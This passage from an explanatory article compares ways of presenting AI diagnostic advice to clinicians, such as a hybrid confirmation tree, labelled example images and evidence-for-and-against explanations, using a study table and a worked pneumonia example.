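Four of the datasets also included AI advice with explanations, in 16 variations. The tree was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of these, about equal in two and less accurate in three. The three less accurate results all came from a task on spotting fake hotel reviews, where people without AI were right only 51% of the time and were therefore poor tiebreakers. Of the four datasets, only the one from Chanda and colleagues' first melanoma study involved clinicians. There the tree was about three points more accurate than explained advice, although explanations hadn't clearly improved on plain advice.

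The tree can't catch errors that the clinician and the system share. If both were wrong about the same 10% of patients, as in the earlier example of overlapping errors, the tree's accuracy would fall from 91.2% to 87%, even if a second clinician settled 80% of the disagreements correctly.

A hospital can partly control which errors these are. If it lowers the system's probability threshold for "pneumonia", the system will miss fewer sick patients, so a shared "no pneumonia" will be more trustworthy. But more healthy patients will need a second clinician, and a shared "pneumonia" will be wrong more often. The hospital could also show the clinician an explanation after both decisions are on record, which would keep the decisions independent and still let her reopen an agreed diagnosis.

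### Who has tested the designs

| Design | Participants | What researchers measured | Main cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images (Solomon and colleagues) | 69 physicians | Accuracy and confidence | Four more images to study |
| Reasons to rule out other diagnoses (Liedeker and colleagues) | Eight physicians | Ratings | More text to read |
| Contrastive explanations (Buçinca and colleagues) | 628 lay people | Accuracy, reliance and learning | More text to read |
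| SepsisLab (Zhang and colleagues) | Five physicians and a nurse | Opinions | Extra laboratory tests |
| Record on similar cases (Behzad and colleagues) | 272 lay people | Accuracy and reliance | One figure to read, but the hospital must track outcomes |
| Hybrid confirmation tree (Berger and colleagues) | Clinicians in the medical datasets, mostly lay people in the rest | Accuracy, from existing decisions | A second clinician for 22–49% of cases |

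The fact-checking result that Buçinca and colleagues cite on presenting evidence for both sides also comes from outside medicine. None of the studies in the table that involved clinicians compared how long the clinicians took with and without the design. This gap matters because clinicians already skip explanations that take little effort to open.

### One patient, two designs

In the earlier example, the doctor and the system both diagnose pneumonia in a 67-year-old man with a fever, a cough and a shadow low in his right lung. In one version the shadow is a new infection, and in the other it is an old scar and something else is causing the fever. The hybrid confirmation tree would accept the diagnosis in both versions. The table shows what the doctor would see with two of the other designs.

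| | The shadow is a new infection | The shadow is an old scar |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled images of pneumonia** | Four X-rays that look like his | Four X-rays that look like his |
| **Evidence for and against, with a scar as the alternative** | Last year's X-ray, with no shadow | Last year's X-ray, with the same shadow |

The labelled images reassure her in both versions. The second design reassures her only when she is right.

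With real patients, the labelled images would separate correct diagnoses from wrong ones less cleanly. Suppose the doctor and the system agree on pneumonia for 75 patients like him, correctly for 68 and wrongly for seven. Suppose also that the images fail to match the patient's X-ray in 10% of the correct cases and 20% of the wrong ones. If the doctor reviews every mismatch, she will recheck about eight patients, only one of whom has a wrong diagnosis. When the images do match, her confidence should rise only from 91% to 92%.

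Suppose that last year's X-ray shows the same shadow in 70% of the wrong cases and in 5% of the correct ones, because a few patients have both a scar and a new infection. She will again reopen about eight cases, but this time about five of them will be wrong. When last year's X-ray is clear, she can be 97% sure that the diagnosis is correct.

The second design does better because it brings in evidence that neither the doctor nor the system had used. If the patient had no earlier X-ray, the design could still name a scar as the alternative, but it would give the doctor nothing to check. She would then have two plausible explanations for the same shadow and might needlessly doubt a correct diagnosis.
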